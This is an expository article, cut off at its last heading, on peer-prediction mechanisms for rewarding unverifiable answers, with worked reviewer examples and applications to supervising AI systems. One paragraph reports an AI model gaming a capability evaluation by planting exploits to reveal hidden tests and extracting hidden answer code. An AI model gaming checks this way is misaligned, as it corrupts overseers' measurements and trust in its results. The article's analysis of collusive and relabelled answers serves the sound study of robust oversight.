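# When neither agents nor the principal gain from gaming a peer-prediction mechanism

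## Paying for answers that nobody can check

Peer prediction is a family of methods for rewarding people or AI systems for answers that nobody can check. Each answer is compared with the answers others gave to the same question, and the reward depends on the comparison. Economists developed the best-known version in the early 2000s for product ratings and reviews of papers, where an objective outcome may not exist, may stay private, or may arrive too late to be useful. The same problem now arises with language models. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) uses peer prediction to rank and train models where reliable supervision is scarce, since a model that is better than its graders can learn to exploit them.

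People who are paid by a formula have a reason to look for ways to game it. Some recent work claims that certain peer-prediction schemes resist this. The argument is that if the score measures the information an answer shares with peers' answers, distorting the answer can only reduce that information and lower the score. A party paid for measuring the information accurately would then have no reason to bias the scoring either. Whether the claim holds for a particular scheme depends on many details, including who the parties are and what each of them knows.

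### The parties, and what gaming means

An agent is a person or AI system that observes something and is paid to report on it. The principal, which some papers call the "overseer" or "center", collects and scores the reports. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) gives the example of a journal editor and peer reviewers. The reviewers have read the paper and the editor has not, so he cannot tell a considered verdict from an invented one.

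A reviewer's signal is what she privately observes, and her report is what she tells the editor. The two can differ without any dishonesty. *Binary-Report Peer Prediction for Real-Valued Signal Spaces* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) points out that people usually observe something richer than the form allows them to say. A reviewer may have pages of impressions but only two options to choose from. Since a report often can't equal the signal, a better standard for honesty is the natural response, the report that an agent would give if it did not try to influence its score. A distortion is any departure from the natural response that the agent makes to raise its score or to serve another aim. A reviewer who rounds a lukewarm impression up to "high" out of habit is giving her natural response, but she is distorting her report if she rounds up because she expects her colleague to be generous.

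Distorting answers to raise a score is a case of specification gaming, which means scoring well on the stated measure without doing what it was meant to reward. METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI models can do, found a recent example when evaluating OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a suite of software tasks. It wanted to measure the model's "50% time horizon", which Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains as the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. In some runs the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a hidden test suite, and in one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR normally counts such runs as failures, which gave an estimated horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, and discarding them gave 71 hours,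 with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of these estimates robust.

This case is easier than the ones peer prediction is designed for, because the evaluators knew what a legitimate solution looked like and could sort the runs. Even so, the headline figure changed by a factor of more than twenty depending on a decision left to the scorer.

### Scoring a forecast

Suppose the answer can later be checked, as when a forecaster states the probability of rain tomorrow. A scoring rule is a formula that turns her stated probability and the actual outcome into points. The rule is proper if she maximises her expected points by stating the probability she believes, and strictly proper if stating any other probability lowers her expected points.

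Not every sensible-looking formula passes. Suppose the rule simply pays her the probability that she gave to whatever happened, and she believes in an 80% chance of rain. Stating 80% earns her 0.68 in expectation (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), but stating 100% earns 0.8, so she exaggerates. The logarithmic rule pays the natural logarithm of that probability instead, and this small change cures the problem:

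- stating 80% earns 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or about −0.50;
- stating 99% earns about −0.93, because the rare dry day now costs a great deal;
- stating 50% earns about −0.69.

In general, a forecaster who believes the probabilities p but reports q expects to lose the sum of p × ln(p/q) over the outcomes, compared with reporting p. That sum is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. The points are negative because probabilities lie below one, but the principal can add a constant to every payment, or multiply every payment by the same positive number, and honest reporting is still her best strategy.

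### Turning a report into a forecast

When no later event will show which answers were right, the principal can pay agents for agreeing with each other, but this can reward misreporting. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser 2004; journal version 2005) gives an example in which a product is equally likely to be good or bad. Buyers of a good product have a satisfactory experience 85% of the time, and buyers of a bad one 45% of the time. A buyer who has a poor experience lowers her opinion of the product but still thinks there is a 54% chance that the next buyer will be satisfied. If the principal pays for agreement, she will hide her poor experience. Lehmann gives a similar example from image labelling, in which a player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to type "lynx" because her partner probably will not know the difference.

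The remedy is to use an agent's report to forecast her peer's report, and then score her on that forecast.

1. The principal starts from the probabilities with which the various signals occur together. He may estimate them from past ratings, and the theory assumes that the agents hold the same probabilities.
2. Each agent reports a signal, without seeing what the others report.
3. For each agent the principal picks a peer, whom Miller and colleagues call the reference rater.
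4. From the agent's report the principal computes, by Bayes' rule, how likely the peer is to give each possible report. This becomes the agent's forecast, although she never states a probability herself.
5. The principal scores the forecast against the peer's actual report with a strictly proper scoring rule, and pays the agent accordingly.

The dissatisfied buyer now has a reason to be honest. If she reports a poor experience, the principal credits her with a forecast of 54% that the next buyer will be satisfied, which is what she believes. If she pretends to have been satisfied, he credits her with 71%. Under the logarithmic rule, her expected score is about −0.69 if she is honest and −0.75 if she lies. The principal can widen this small difference by multiplying all the payments, and can use the same multiplier to compensate buyers for the effort of forming an opinion.

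The mechanism requires different signals to imply different forecasts, a condition that Miller and colleagues call stochastic relevance. If two signals implied the same forecast, reporting either would earn the same score, and the agent would have no reason to report the true one rather than the other. In their model, two signals imply the same forecast only by numerical coincidence. The requirement of shared probabilities in step 1 is harder to meet. Lehmann doubts that most real applications meet it, because the principal has to know what the agents believed beforehand and how each signal changes their beliefs.

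### Two reviewers

A smaller example makes the incentives easier to follow. Two reviewers read the same paper, and each privately finds its quality "high" or "low". Their signals occur together with these probabilities:

| | Colleague sees "high" | Colleague sees "low" |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer sees "high"** | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| **Reviewer sees "low"** | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Each reviewer sees "high" half the time. When a reviewer sees "high", her colleague also sees "high" with probability 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The editor therefore treats a report of "high" as an 80% forecast that the colleague will say "high", and a report of "low" as an 80% forecast of "low". Under the logarithmic score, a reviewer earns ln 0.8, about −0.22, when the two reports match, and ln 0.2, about −1.61, when they differ.

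Take a reviewer who saw "high" and expects her colleague to be honest. If she reports "high", the reports match with probability 0.8, and she earns 0.8 × (−0.22) + 0.2 × (−1.61), about −0.50. If she reports "low", they match with probability only 0.2, and she earns about −1.33. The lie costs her 0.83 points. The sums are the same for a reviewer who saw "low". (Because the two signals are equally common, the score takes just two values here and amounts to a payment for agreement. The detour through a forecast earns its keep in cases like the dissatisfied buyer's, where an agent's own signal leaves her expecting to be in the minority.)

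Honest reporting by both reviewers is thus a Bayes–Nash equilibrium. A strategy specifies what an agent reports after each signal she might receive, and a set of strategies, one per agent, is a Bayes–Nash equilibrium if no agent can raise her expected score by changing only her own strategy. Papers in this field usually call a mechanism "truthful" if honest reporting is such an equilibrium. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) points out that, because gains are measured in expectation, existing mechanisms rely on agents valuing points linearly, so that twice the points are worth twice as much to them. A reviewer who gets a bonus only for passing some threshold does not value points this way, and may prefer a gamble to the highest average score. Miller and colleagues suggest paying in lottery tickets, so that the score sets the chance of winning a fixed prize.

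Dominance is a much stronger condition, because a dominant strategy must be at least as good as any other whatever the other participants do. Honesty is not dominant for the reviewers. Suppose the colleague has stopped reading and writes "high" on everything. A reviewer who saw "low" and says so earns −1.61 for certain, but would have earned −0.22 by saying "high". The weather forecaster doesn't have this problem, because nobody else's conduct affects whether it rains. Lehmann therefore advises against peer comparison whenever the principal can learn the truth. A proper scoring rule applied to the actual outcome makes honesty dominant, at least for agents who care only about their expected points.

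### The better-paid constant answer

If both reviewers write "high" for every paper, their reports always match, so each scores −0.22 every time. A reviewer who switched to "low" alone would score −1.61, so this is also an equilibrium. Both reviewers score higher than the −0.50 they would get in the honest equilibrium, but the editor learns nothing about any paper.

| What both reviewers do | Expected score of each | Can one gain by deviating alone? | What the editor learns |
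|---|---|---|---|
| Report honestly | −0.50 | No | Both signals |
| Always say "high" | −0.22 | No | Nothing |
| Always say "low" | −0.22 | No | Nothing |
| Always say the opposite | −0.50 | No | Both signals, if he knows to swap the labels |

Honest reviewers sometimes disagree, which lowers their pay, while reviewers who ignore the paper and all give the same answer always agree. Changing the scoring rule does not help in this example. Under the quadratic rule, another standard choice, honesty earns 0.68 and the constant answer earns 0.92. Any strictly proper rule pays more for a forecast that leaned towards the actual report than for one that leaned away from it. For at least one of the two answers, reviewers who all give that answer will therefore always earn more than honest reviewers, whose reports only sometimes match.

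The same weakness appears with other numbers. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) shows that the truthful equilibrium typically does not have the highest expected payoff. For questions with two possible signals, a carefully chosen scoring rule and a modified mechanism can make honesty pay more than any other equilibrium. But this depends on one signal being more common than the other. When the two are equally common, as in the example, reviewers who both say the opposite of what they saw produce reports with the same statistics as honest ones, so no rule based only on the reports can pay them differently.

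Miller and colleagues foresaw that raters might collude, and proposed drawing the peers at random after the reports are in. This makes private deals harder but does little against "always say high", which a reviewer can follow without knowing who her peer will be. They also observe that with at least three raters the principal can balance the budget by charging each rater for someone else's score, so that the payments add up to zero and the raters cannot all profit from colluding. This removes the extra pay for the constant answer but doesn't reward honesty, because identical honest reviewers also average zero and have to read the papers. In an online experiment, paid participants did drift towards untruthful answers of this better-paid kind.

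### What the designer has to settle

In the mechanism above, a reviewer cannot gain by distorting its report when its colleague is honest, but two reviewers can gain by settling on the same uninformative answer. Anyone proposing an improvement, including scores based on mutual information, has to specify which of these cases it covers and what assumptions it requires about the other agents.

The designer must also ask whether the principal can gain by distorting the scoring, because the mechanism relies on the principal to score honestly. Miller and colleagues say that honesty is a rater's best policy as long as she trusts the center to do the updating correctly. But suppose the editor has three or more reviewers and keeps whatever he does not pay out. He could read the reports first and then choose, as each reviewer's peer, someone who disagreed with her. Her score would drop from −0.22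 to −1.61, and she could not tell this from bad luck. He could do this because the mechanism draws peers late, which was meant to hinder collusion among the reviewers. To address this kind of problem, *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (Robertson and Koyejo, 2025) treats the overseer as another player and pays it the sum of the agents' scores. An editor paid this way would have no reason to lower scores, but he might well want to raise them.

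## Choosing a score that falls when an agent distorts its answer

The constant answer paid well in the reviewers' example because the editor had fixed his forecasts in advance and kept to them even when neither report revealed anything about the other. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, propose paying each agent for the information her report shares with a peer's. The constant answer then earns nothing. No strategy earns more than honesty, because a reviewer can't make her answer more informative about her colleague's by changing it.

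### Measuring what two reports share

Two reports are independent if knowing one does not change the odds of the other. The probability of each pair of answers is then the product of the two answers' separate probabilities. The further the actual probabilities lie from these products, the more the reports reveal about each other. The f-mutual information is a family of measures of that distance. For reports X and Y it is

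I_f(X; Y) = the sum, over all pairs (x, y), of P(x)P(y) × f( P(x, y) / (P(x)P(y)) ).

Here f can be any convex function with f(1) = 0. Convex means that a straight line between two points of the graph never runs below the graph. If the reports are independent, every ratio is one and the sum is zero. Otherwise, convexity keeps the sum from going negative. Setting f(t) = t ln t gives Shannon's mutual information, the standard measure in information theory. Setting f(t) = ½|t − 1| gives half the sum of |P(x, y) − P(x)P(y)|, called TVD-MI after the total variation distance.

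Each of the two reviewers sees "high" half the time, so independent reports would give every pair a probability of 0.25. The actual probabilities are 0.4 for the two matching pairs and 0.1 for the others, so each differs from 0.25 by 0.15. TVD-MI is half the sum of these differences, which for two honest reviewers is half of 4 × 0.15, or 0.30. (Kong and Schoenebeck omit the factor of one half, so they would get 0.60.) The measure lies between 0 and 1, but with two possible answers it cannot exceed 0.5, the value for reviewers who always agree and see each answer equally often.

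Shannon's measure gives about 0.19 for the same reports, which equals the gain in average logarithmic score from having a report. An honest reviewer scored −0.50 on average, while a forecaster with no report would have said 50% and scored −0.69. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that the measure and the gain are always equal when the forecasts are correct. They differ when the reviewers stop being honest. If both write "high" every time, the old mechanism gives them 0.47 more than the uninformed forecast would score, although the mutual information has dropped to zero. The editor could fix this only by working out how the reviewers were now behaving and updating his probabilities to match.

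### Why distorting an answer cannot raise the score

Suppose one reviewer turns "low" into "high" half the time while her colleague stays honest. The pairs of reports then have these probabilities:

| | Colleague says "high" | Colleague says "low" |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer says "high"** | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| **Reviewer says "low"** | 0.05 | 0.20 |

She now says "high" 75% of the time, so independent reports would give 0.375 in each cell of the top row and 0.125 in each cell of the bottom row. Each actual cell differs from its independent value by 0.075, so the TVD-MI falls from 0.30 to 0.15. If she says "high" every time, it falls to zero.

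Both are post-processing, which means computing a report from only one's own signal and private randomness. The data processing inequality is the theorem that post-processing one variable cannot raise its f-mutual information with another. The proof for TVD-MI takes four steps. Here θ(r|x) is the probability that the reviewer reports r after seeing x, and D(x, y) is the excess P(x, y) − P(x)P(y), where y is the colleague's report.

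1. Her report depends on her colleague's only through her own signal. So P(r, y) is the sum over x of θ(r|x)P(x, y), and P(r)P(y) is the sum over x of θ(r|x)P(x)P(y).
2. Subtracting, the excess for the reported pair (r, y) is the sum over x of θ(r|x)D(x, y).
3. The absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values. The size of the new excess is therefore at most the sum over x of θ(r|x)|D(x, y)|.
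4. Now add up over all reports r. For each signal x the probabilities θ(r|x) add to one, so the bound adds up to the original total of |D(x, y)|.

The loss occurs because positive and negative excesses partly cancel in step 3. In the example, the excess for a report of "high" is +0.15 from papers she liked plus half of −0.15 from papers she didn't, which leaves 0.075.

For the other members of the family, the argument needs one change, which is to use Jensen's inequality (a convex function of an average is never more than the average of the function). The inequality applies because the ratio P(r, y)/(P(r)P(y)) is a weighted average of the ratios for the signals behind the report. Shannon's measure falls from 0.19 to 0.06 under the same distortion.

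The proof doesn't assume the colleague is honest, since y can be whatever the colleague chooses to report. But Step 1 can fail in practice if the reviewer's report draws on something other than her signal that also affects her colleague's report, such as the output of a language model they both consulted. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) examines this case.

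### The Mutual Information Paradigm

Kong and Schoenebeck turn the inequality into a payment rule, the Mutual Information Paradigm. The principal picks a random peer for each agent and pays the agent the f-mutual information between their two reports. Honesty is then a dominant strategy among those that post-process the agent's own signal.

The inequality also applies to the peer. If the colleague distorts his answers, the honest reviewer's expected pay cannot rise either. So when an honest agent turns dishonest, nobody's expected pay goes up, and no combination of strategies pays anyone more than universal honesty. The older mechanism lacked this property, and some measures of information lack it too. Kong and Schoenebeck build another family of measures from proper scoring rules, based on how much an agent's signal improves the forecast of her peer's. Under those measures, an agent still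 cannot gain by distorting her own answer, but a peer's distortion may raise her pay, so honesty is dominant but may not be the best-paid outcome for the group.

The inequality concerns what an agent does with a signal she already has, but getting a signal may take work, as it does for reviewers. If the editor pays k dollars per point of TVD-MI, reading a paper is worth 0.30k dollars to a reviewer if her colleague also reads it, and nothing if he doesn't. Reading the papers therefore can't be a dominant strategy, even though honest reporting can be. Kong and Schoenebeck show that an agent who must work for her signals does best to work on every task or on none, and that she works only if she expects enough of the others to do so.

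Kong and Schoenebeck acknowledge that their paradigm involves some "wishful thinking". The principal would have to pay according to the probabilities of all pairs of reports, but he sees only one report from each agent. If the agents answer many similar questions, he can use the observed frequencies instead, but with few questions the frequencies are unreliable. If two reviewers each judge two papers by tossing a coin, there is a one-in-four chance that both reviewers give each answer once. The observed frequencies then show perfect dependence, with a TVD-MI of 0.5. On average, these reviewers would earn 0.125 for reports that contain no information. The guarantee that Kong and Schoenebeck prove for observed frequencies assumes infinitely many questions.

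### Correlated Agreement

The Correlated Agreement mechanism needs only three tasks if the principal knows which answers tend to occur together. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues developed it in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) from a scheme that Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed in 2013 for yes-or-no questions. With two agents, it works as follows.

1. The principal gives each agent two or more similar tasks in random order, with at least one task in common and at least three in total.
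2. He picks a shared task as the bonus task, and two other tasks as penalty tasks, one from each agent's list. The agents do not know which tasks these are.
3. He counts two answers as agreeing if honest agents give them together on the same task more often than chance would produce, that is, if D(x, y) is positive. Agreement scores 1 and anything else scores 0.
4. He pays both agents the score for their reports on the bonus task, minus the score for one agent's report on her penalty task set against the other's report on a different one.

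Subtracting agreement on different papers from agreement on the same paper cancels any reward for using a popular answer. Honest reviewers agree 80% of the time on the same paper and 50% on different papers, so each earns 0.30 on average. Reviewers who both write "high" on everything agree 100% of the time in both cases, so they earn zero.

For honest agents, the expected payment equals the TVD-MI, which is 0.30 here. The expected payment is the sum of D(x, y) over the pairs where it is positive. Since D(x, y) sums to zero over all pairs, the positive values add up to half the sum of the absolute values, which is the TVD-MI.

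The equality between an agent's pay and the TVD-MI of the reports depends on the reports being correlated in the way the principal assumed. Kong and Schoenebeck show, for yes-or-no questions, that when an agent reports dishonestly, the TVD-MI is only an upper limit on her pay. If a reviewer swaps the two labels while her colleague is honest, her reports match his on 20% of shared papers and 50% of different ones, so she earns −0.30 even though the TVD-MI is still 0.30.

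Step 3 credits answers that tend to go together, and not only identical ones, because rewarding exact matches invites agents to blur their answers. Suppose the form has three grades, and honest reviewers' signals occur together like this:

| | Colleague: "excellent" | Colleague: "good" | Colleague: "poor" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer: "excellent"** | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| **Reviewer: "good"** | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
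| **Reviewer: "poor"** | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.46 |

If only exact matches count, honest reviewers score 0.385 (agreement of 0.76 on the same paper, minus 0.375 on different papers). If both write "excellent" whenever they mean "good", they score 0.42. Correlated Agreement counts "excellent" and "good" as agreeing, so honest reviewers already score 0.42 and gain nothing by reporting "good" as "excellent".

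Mixing "excellent" and "good" doesn't lower the score either, and the same is true of TVD-MI. Both grades make a colleague's "excellent" or "good" more likely than usual and his "poor" less likely, so the excesses that the reviewer mixes have the same sign and nothing cancels in step 3 of the proof. Shnayder and colleagues therefore claim only "informed truthfulness", which means that no pair of strategies scores higher than honesty and any strategy that ignores the signal scores strictly lower, but some strategies that discard part of the signal may score the same. Shannon's measure does fall when the grades are mixed, from 0.44 to 0.41, because detail is lost.

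The researchers tested how often this matters on 325,523 peer grades from 104 questions on a large online-course platform. Counting only exact matches would have made honesty the highest-scoring behaviour on about a third of the questions with three grades, and on none of those with more. Correlated Agreement removes the gain from blurring on every question. On roughly half of the questions, though, at least two grades were related to the peer's grades in the same way, so a student could have merged them without lowering their score. The researchers estimated these patterns by assuming, as they acknowledge, that the students graded honestly. They also prove that no scheme of this type that uses only the signs of the correlations can do better.

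A principal who doesn't know the signs can estimate them from the reports. Shnayder and colleagues split the tasks into two halves and use each half to set the scoring for the other, so that no report affects the rule used to score it. The guarantee then becomes approximate. With high probability, no strategy beats honesty by more than a small amount epsilon. The number of tasks needed grows with 1/epsilon² and with the cube of the number of possible answers.

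### An exact guarantee from a few tasks

Kong (2019), in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*, asked whether honesty could be exactly dominant with a fixed number of tasks and no prior knowledge. The probability of any sequence of reports on d tasks is a product of d pair probabilities, so the average payment under any rule is a polynomial in those probabilities. Shannon's mutual information contains logarithms and TVD-MI contains absolute values, so neither is a polynomial, and no rule that uses a fixed number of tasks can pay either one exactly, on average, for every possible pattern of reports. Correlated Agreement avoids the absolute value only because the principal supplies the sign of each term.

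Kong uses the determinant, a number that can be computed from any square table. For the two reviewers, it is the product of the two matching probabilities minus the product of the two mismatching ones, 0.4 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.15. It is zero for independent reports. When an agent post-processes her signal, she multiplies the determinant by the determinant of the table that describes her strategy, which always lies between −1 and 1. Squaring removes the sign, so the squared determinant can only fall or stay the same. It is also a polynomial, so a finite number of tasks is enough.

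With two possible answers, four papers will do:

- The editor splits the papers into two pairs.
- A pair counts +1 if the reviewers agree on both papers and said "high" to one and "low" to the other. It counts −1 if each reviewer used both answers but they disagree on both papers. Anything else counts 0.
- He multiplies the two counts and pays each reviewer the result.

Honest reviewers get +1 on a given pair with probability 0.32 and −1 with probability 0.02, for an average of 0.30. The pairs are independent, so the average payment is 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09. With two possible answers, the average payment is always the square of the TVD-MI. The reviewer who turns "low" into "high" half the time earns 0.0225 on average, and the one who always says "high" earns nothing.

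If the editor knew that honest reviewers tend to agree, the first pair would be enough. The second pair makes that knowledge unnecessary. If the colleague reports the opposite of what he sees, both pairs average −0.30 and the product is again 0.09. Honesty is still a best strategy against him, which makes it dominant.

Kong's mechanism needs 2n tasks for questions with n possible answers. It assumes that the tasks are independent and look alike beforehand, and that each agent applies the same reporting rule to all of them. The agents need not share any beliefs about how the signals are distributed. The assumption about reporting has since become less restrictive. *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (Kong, 2026) reports that recent work shows an agent cannot gain even by looking across all her signals before she answers, as long as the others treat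 every task alike.

The exactness holds only on average, and single payments are noisy. In the four-paper version, an honest reviewer receives nothing about 88% of the time and occasionally has to pay. Zhang and colleagues preferred to build on Correlated Agreement partly because the alternatives often have complicated designs or highly variable scores. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (2026) examines, among other questions, how quickly the variance falls as the number of tasks grows.

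Some of the mechanism's other limits are unavoidable. In the 2026 paper, Kong considers every finite-task rule whose average payment is zero for independent reports and never rises when reports are post-processed. If both agents choose among n answers, every such rule pays zero on average with fewer than 2n tasks, so a five-star scale needs at least ten tasks. If one agent has a five-star scale and the other can only say yes or no, the first agent earns zero on average whatever she does.

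There is a similar problem with a form that offers "accept", "reject" and "undecided". Suppose the answers "accept" and "reject" each make the same answer from a colleague more likely, while "undecided" says nothing about what he will answer. One of Kong's examples has this structure, with the following probabilities in eighteenths:

| | Colleague: "accept" | Colleague: "reject" | Colleague: "undecided" |
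|---|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer: "accept"** | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| **Reviewer: "reject"** | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| **Reviewer: "undecided"** | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The reports depend on each other, with a TVD-MI of 0.11, but the determinant is zero because the last row is the average of the other two. Honest reviewers would therefore earn nothing on average, the same as reviewers who never read the paper. Kong proves that when both reviewers choose from the same number of answers, the average payment under any rule of this kind contains the squared determinant as a factor, so no other rule of this kind would fix the problem. A designer with such a form has to drop an answer, use some knowledge of the correlations, or accept an approximate guarantee.

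### From "no gain" to "dominant strategy"

A flat fee for every review guarantees that an agent gains nothing by distorting its answer, since every answer earns the same. *More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks* (2021) therefore also requires, in its definition of dominant truthfulness, that an agent who believes the others are honest earn strictly more from honesty than from any uninformative strategy. A mutual information measure meets this condition whenever honest reports are dependent and the measure detects the dependence. The determinant does not always detect it.

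Robertson and Koyejo, who apply TVD-MI to AI systems, explicitly infer dominance from the data processing inequality, but only for strategies that are functions of the agent's own signal. The inference is sound for those strategies. They also claim that honesty is the unique maximiser when signals are non-degenerate and f is strictly convex, meaning that its graph has no straight stretches. The function t ln t, which gives Shannon's measure, is strictly convex. The reviewers' example shows that the uniqueness claim is too strong.

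| Reviewer | Colleague | Shannon | TVD-MI | Correlated Agreement | Squared determinant (four papers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Honest | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Turns "low" into "high" half the time | Honest | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Always says "high" | Honest | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swaps the labels | Honest | 0.19 | 0.30 | −0.30 | 0.09 |
| Honest | Swaps the labels | 0.19 | 0.30 | −0.30 | 0.09 |
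| Swaps the labels | Swaps the labels | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.09 |

A reviewer who swaps "high" and "low" earns the same score as an honest one under Shannon's measure. Kong proves that this happens with every score that satisfies the data processing inequality. Swapping the labels and swapping them back are both post-processing, so neither can raise the score, and the honest and swapped reports must score the same.

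Strict convexity does rule out mixing. If an agent sometimes gives the same report after two different signals, and those signals imply different forecasts of an honest peer's report, Jensen's inequality is strict and her expected score falls. The only strategies that never mix signals in this way are relabellings, in which each signal has its own report. Honesty is therefore the unique maximiser up to a relabelling, an exception that Kong and Schoenebeck make in their own theorem. Even this result does not extend to TVD-MI, which Robertson and Koyejo recommend. Its f has a kink at 1 and is linear on both sides, which is why merging "excellent" with "good" did not lower the score.

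Correlated Agreement is the only score in the table that penalises a lone swap, but it does not make honesty a dominant strategy. A reviewer whose colleague swaps the labels earns −0.30 by being honest and 0.30 by swapping too. No score computed from the reports alone could both penalise a lone swap and make honesty dominant here, because the reports have the same statistics whichever reviewer swaps, and when both swap they look like honest reports. Dominance therefore requires honest reports to pay at least as much as reports with one swap, in case the colleague is honest, and no more than them, in case the colleague swaps. The two payments must then be equal, which leaves a lone swap unpenalised.

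Kong and Schoenebeck prove more broadly that no truthful mechanism can always pay agents strictly more for honesty than for every relabelling of their signals. This is because a principal who knows nothing about how the signals are distributed cannot tell honest agents from agents who, in a world where the signals are relabelled, undo the relabelling in their reports.

They consider this a minor defect, because relabelling seems unnatural and risky and takes as much effort as telling the truth. Shnayder and colleagues agree, adding that relabelling requires coordination and brings no benefit. This argument is persuasive for a form with two boxes, and an editor who reads a single clearly bad paper himself will notice if the labels are swapped. It is less persuasive when the reports are free text, as they are for Robertson and Koyejo's AI systems. Any rewriting that a reader could in principle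 undo counts as a relabelling there, and the inequality gives an agent no reason to prefer the plain version.

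## Removing the principal's reasons to distort the scoring

The data processing inequality limits what a reviewer can gain by distorting her answers, as long as the editor bases her pay on mutual information, as he promised. She can't easily check that he does, because she doesn't see her colleague's report, and the editor may report a false score if he would profit from it. Two recent designs respond by rewarding the scorer as well. Robertson and Koyejo's scorer earns more when it detects more shared information, while the scorers in Qiu and colleagues' design earn more for accurate forecasts.

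### A game in which the overseer also earns a score

Robertson and Koyejo treat the overseer as one more agent, with limited abilities and a payoff of its own. Their game has four steps.

1. Nature produces a series of sources, such as papers to review, and gives each agent a private signal about each source.
2. Each agent turns its signals into reports.
3. The overseer applies a rule to the reports of each pair of agents and estimates how much information they share.
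4. The mechanism pays everyone. An agent earns the sum of the estimates for the pairs it belongs to, and the overseer earns the sum of what the agents earn.

When the measure is TVD-MI, the overseer's rule is a critic, meaning a rule or model that classifies whether two reports come from the same source. The critic labels both real pairs, in which the two reports are about the same paper, and shuffled pairs, in which they are about different papers. Its true-positive rate is the share of real pairs it labels "same source", and its true-negative rate is the share of shuffled pairs it labels "shuffled". The TVD-MI estimate is the sum of the two rates minus one.

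The money in step 4 comes from "the mechanism", not the overseer. At a journal, this would mean the publisher pays both the reviewers and the editor. If two reviewers each earn 0.30, the editor earns 0.60.

### Why a critic cannot overstate the information

An overseer with this contract wants the estimate to be as high as possible. The design works because the estimate can't exceed the TVD-MI. The proof again uses the excess D(x, y) = P(x, y) − P(x)P(y).

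1. The true-positive rate is the sum of P(x, y) over all the pairs that the critic labels "same source".
2. The critic wrongly accepts shuffled pairs at a rate equal to the sum of P(x)P(y) over those same pairs. The true-negative rate is one minus this.
3. The two rates minus one therefore equal the sum of D(x, y) over the pairs that the critic accepts.
4. Accepting a pair with a positive excess raises the sum, and accepting one with a negative excess lowers it. The sum is highest when the critic accepts exactly the pairs with a positive excess, and it then equals the TVD-MI.

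A critic that sometimes tosses a coin does no better, since it only counts part of an excess instead of all or none of it. For the two reviewers, the excess is +0.15 for each matching pair and −0.15 for each mismatching one, which gives the following scores when both are honest:

| The critic says "same source" | True-positive rate | True-negative rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| if the reports match | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
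| if both reports are "high" | 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| always | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| never | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| if the reports differ | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.30 |

If real and shuffled pairs are equally common, a critic's score is always twice its accuracy minus one, so the highest-scoring critic is also the most accurate. The first rule labels 65% of these pairs correctly. A critic that accepts every pair earns the editor nothing, because it accepts shuffled pairs as often as real ones.

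Robertson and Koyejo write that the bound is tight when the rule perfectly separates real pairs from shuffled ones. The matching rule is far from perfect and still reaches the ceiling of 0.30, so this condition is stricter than necessary. *Identity-Link IRT for Label-Free LLM Evaluation* (2025) states it correctly: the score equals the TVD-MI at the optimal critic, which accepts a pair when it is more probable as a real pair than as a shuffled one. That paper also notes that, among f-divergences, only total variation (up to a constant factor) has a bounded yes-or-no critic as its optimum. This is a practical advantage, since any language model can answer a yes-or-no question, including one whose provider doesn't reveal the probabilities behind its output. (Readers who compare the formulas will find a stray factor of two. Robertson and Koyejo define TVD-MI with the factor of one half, drop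 the half in one place and in an appendix equate TVD-MI with half the critic's score. With the half in the definition, the best critic's score and the TVD-MI are equal.)

The proof applies to a critic that judges one pair at a time. Robertson and Koyejo's formula also allows rules that use a whole batch of pairs, and for those the bound can fail. Suppose the critic receives three pairs that are either all real or all shuffled, and says "same source" if at least two of them match. Its true-positive rate rises to about 0.90 while its true-negative rate stays at 0.5, so it scores 0.40 for reports with a TVD-MI of 0.30. With large enough batches, it would score almost 1 for any reports that are even slightly dependent. The critic in their experiments sees one pair at a time. Its prompt offers three labels, for significant, little or no evidence of a shared source. The bound still holds if each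 label has a fixed value between 0 and 1, because a value of one half has the same effect as a coin toss.

### What the overseer's incentive does for the agents

The argument that agents don't gain from gaming the mechanism depends on the argument that the overseer doesn't either. The data processing inequality applies to the TVD-MI, but the agents' scores are the critic's estimate of it, and a poor critic can reward them for blurring their answers. A critic that counted only exact matches did this on the form with three grades. An editor who earns the sum of the reviewers' scores has a reason to prevent this. If he also counts "excellent" paired with "good" as a sign of a common source, honest reviewers earn more, so he does too, and the reviewers no longer gain from blurring.

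Robertson and Koyejo conclude that truthful estimation is the overseer's best response. This is right for the choice among critics, with two qualifications. An overseer can only use the best critic it can find, so a well-meaning but weak overseer will underpay everybody. There is also a worthless equilibrium in which both reviewers always write "high" and the critic always answers "same source". All three earn zero, and none of them can do better by changing alone. The honest equilibrium pays more than this one, whereas under the older mechanism honesty did not pay more than the constant answer.

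### Paying experts for accurate forecasts

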